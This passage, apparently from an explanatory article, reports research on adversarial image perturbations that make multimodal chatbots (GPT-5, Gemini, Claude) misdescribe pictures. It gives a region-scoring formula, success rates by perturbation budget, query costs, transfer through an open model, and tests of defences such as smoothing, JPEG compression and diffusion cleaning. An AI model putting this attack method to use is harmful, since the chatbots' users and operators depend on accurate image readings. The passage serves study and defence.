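Here D is how much the neutral description changes, C is how far the chatbot's answers allow the target as a possibility, I is how far its answers match the suggestion, and S is how far the neutral description moves from the original object towards the target. Each runs from 0 to 1. A region with D = 0.5, C = 0.2, I = 0.4 and S = 0.1 scores 0.345. The attack allows the full 16 steps in high-scoring regions and smaller changes elsewhere.

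This made little difference on GPT-5, where the success rate without it was already 91%, but it raised the rate on Claude from 19% to 70%. The queries cost about 15 to 21 cents per picture. An attacker can avoid querying the commercial chatbot by putting the questions to Qwen3-VL, an open model, instead. The attack then still succeeded 93%, 81% and 64% of the time.

Estimating gradients from queries, as in the attack on Google Cloud Vision, worked far worse. An older method of this kind used about 800 queries per picture and succeeded on 3% of pictures with GPT-5, 2% with Gemini and none with Claude. A chatbot returns sentences rather than the numerical scores that Google's service gave, so it is much harder to tell whether a tiny change has helped.

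The perturbation budget had a large effect, especially on Claude. The table shows results for the attack that queries the chatbot itself, with a threshold of 0.3.

| Chatbot | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 70% |

The high rates therefore depend on changes far larger than the change made to the panda picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's distortion figures correspond to a typical change of about 8 brightness steps per value, which may well be visible as faint grain in a clear sky or on a plain wall, although they call their altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals.

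### More thinking, compression and cleaning

Letting the chatbot reason for longer before it answered hardly helped. With extended thinking, the attack that queries Qwen3-VL succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60% of cases instead of 64%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 100 pairs. We'd expect this if the error arises in the image encoder, because the language model would then be reasoning about a picture that the encoder had already misrepresented.

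Processing the picture first helped more. In a test with 50 pictures, averaging neighbouring pixels lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 94% to 56%, but such smoothing also removes detail that a chatbot may need for ordinary pictures. JPEG compression left the rate at 90% or above.

The researchers also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand through the chatbots' ordinary websites and report an overall success rate of 92%. That is higher than the 79.3% average in their main test, so the pictures they selected may have been unusually effective. Still, the result shows that any processing the websites apply doesn't reliably remove the perturbation.

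Wang and colleagues tested a stronger defence on four open chatbots, in which a diffusion model cleans each picture. Their own attack's average success rate fell from 88.6% to 42.7%, and M-Attack's fell from 60.7% to 13.8%. Adaptive attacks have weakened this kind of cleaning on classifiers, so it would probably protect a chatbot less well than it did in these tests.
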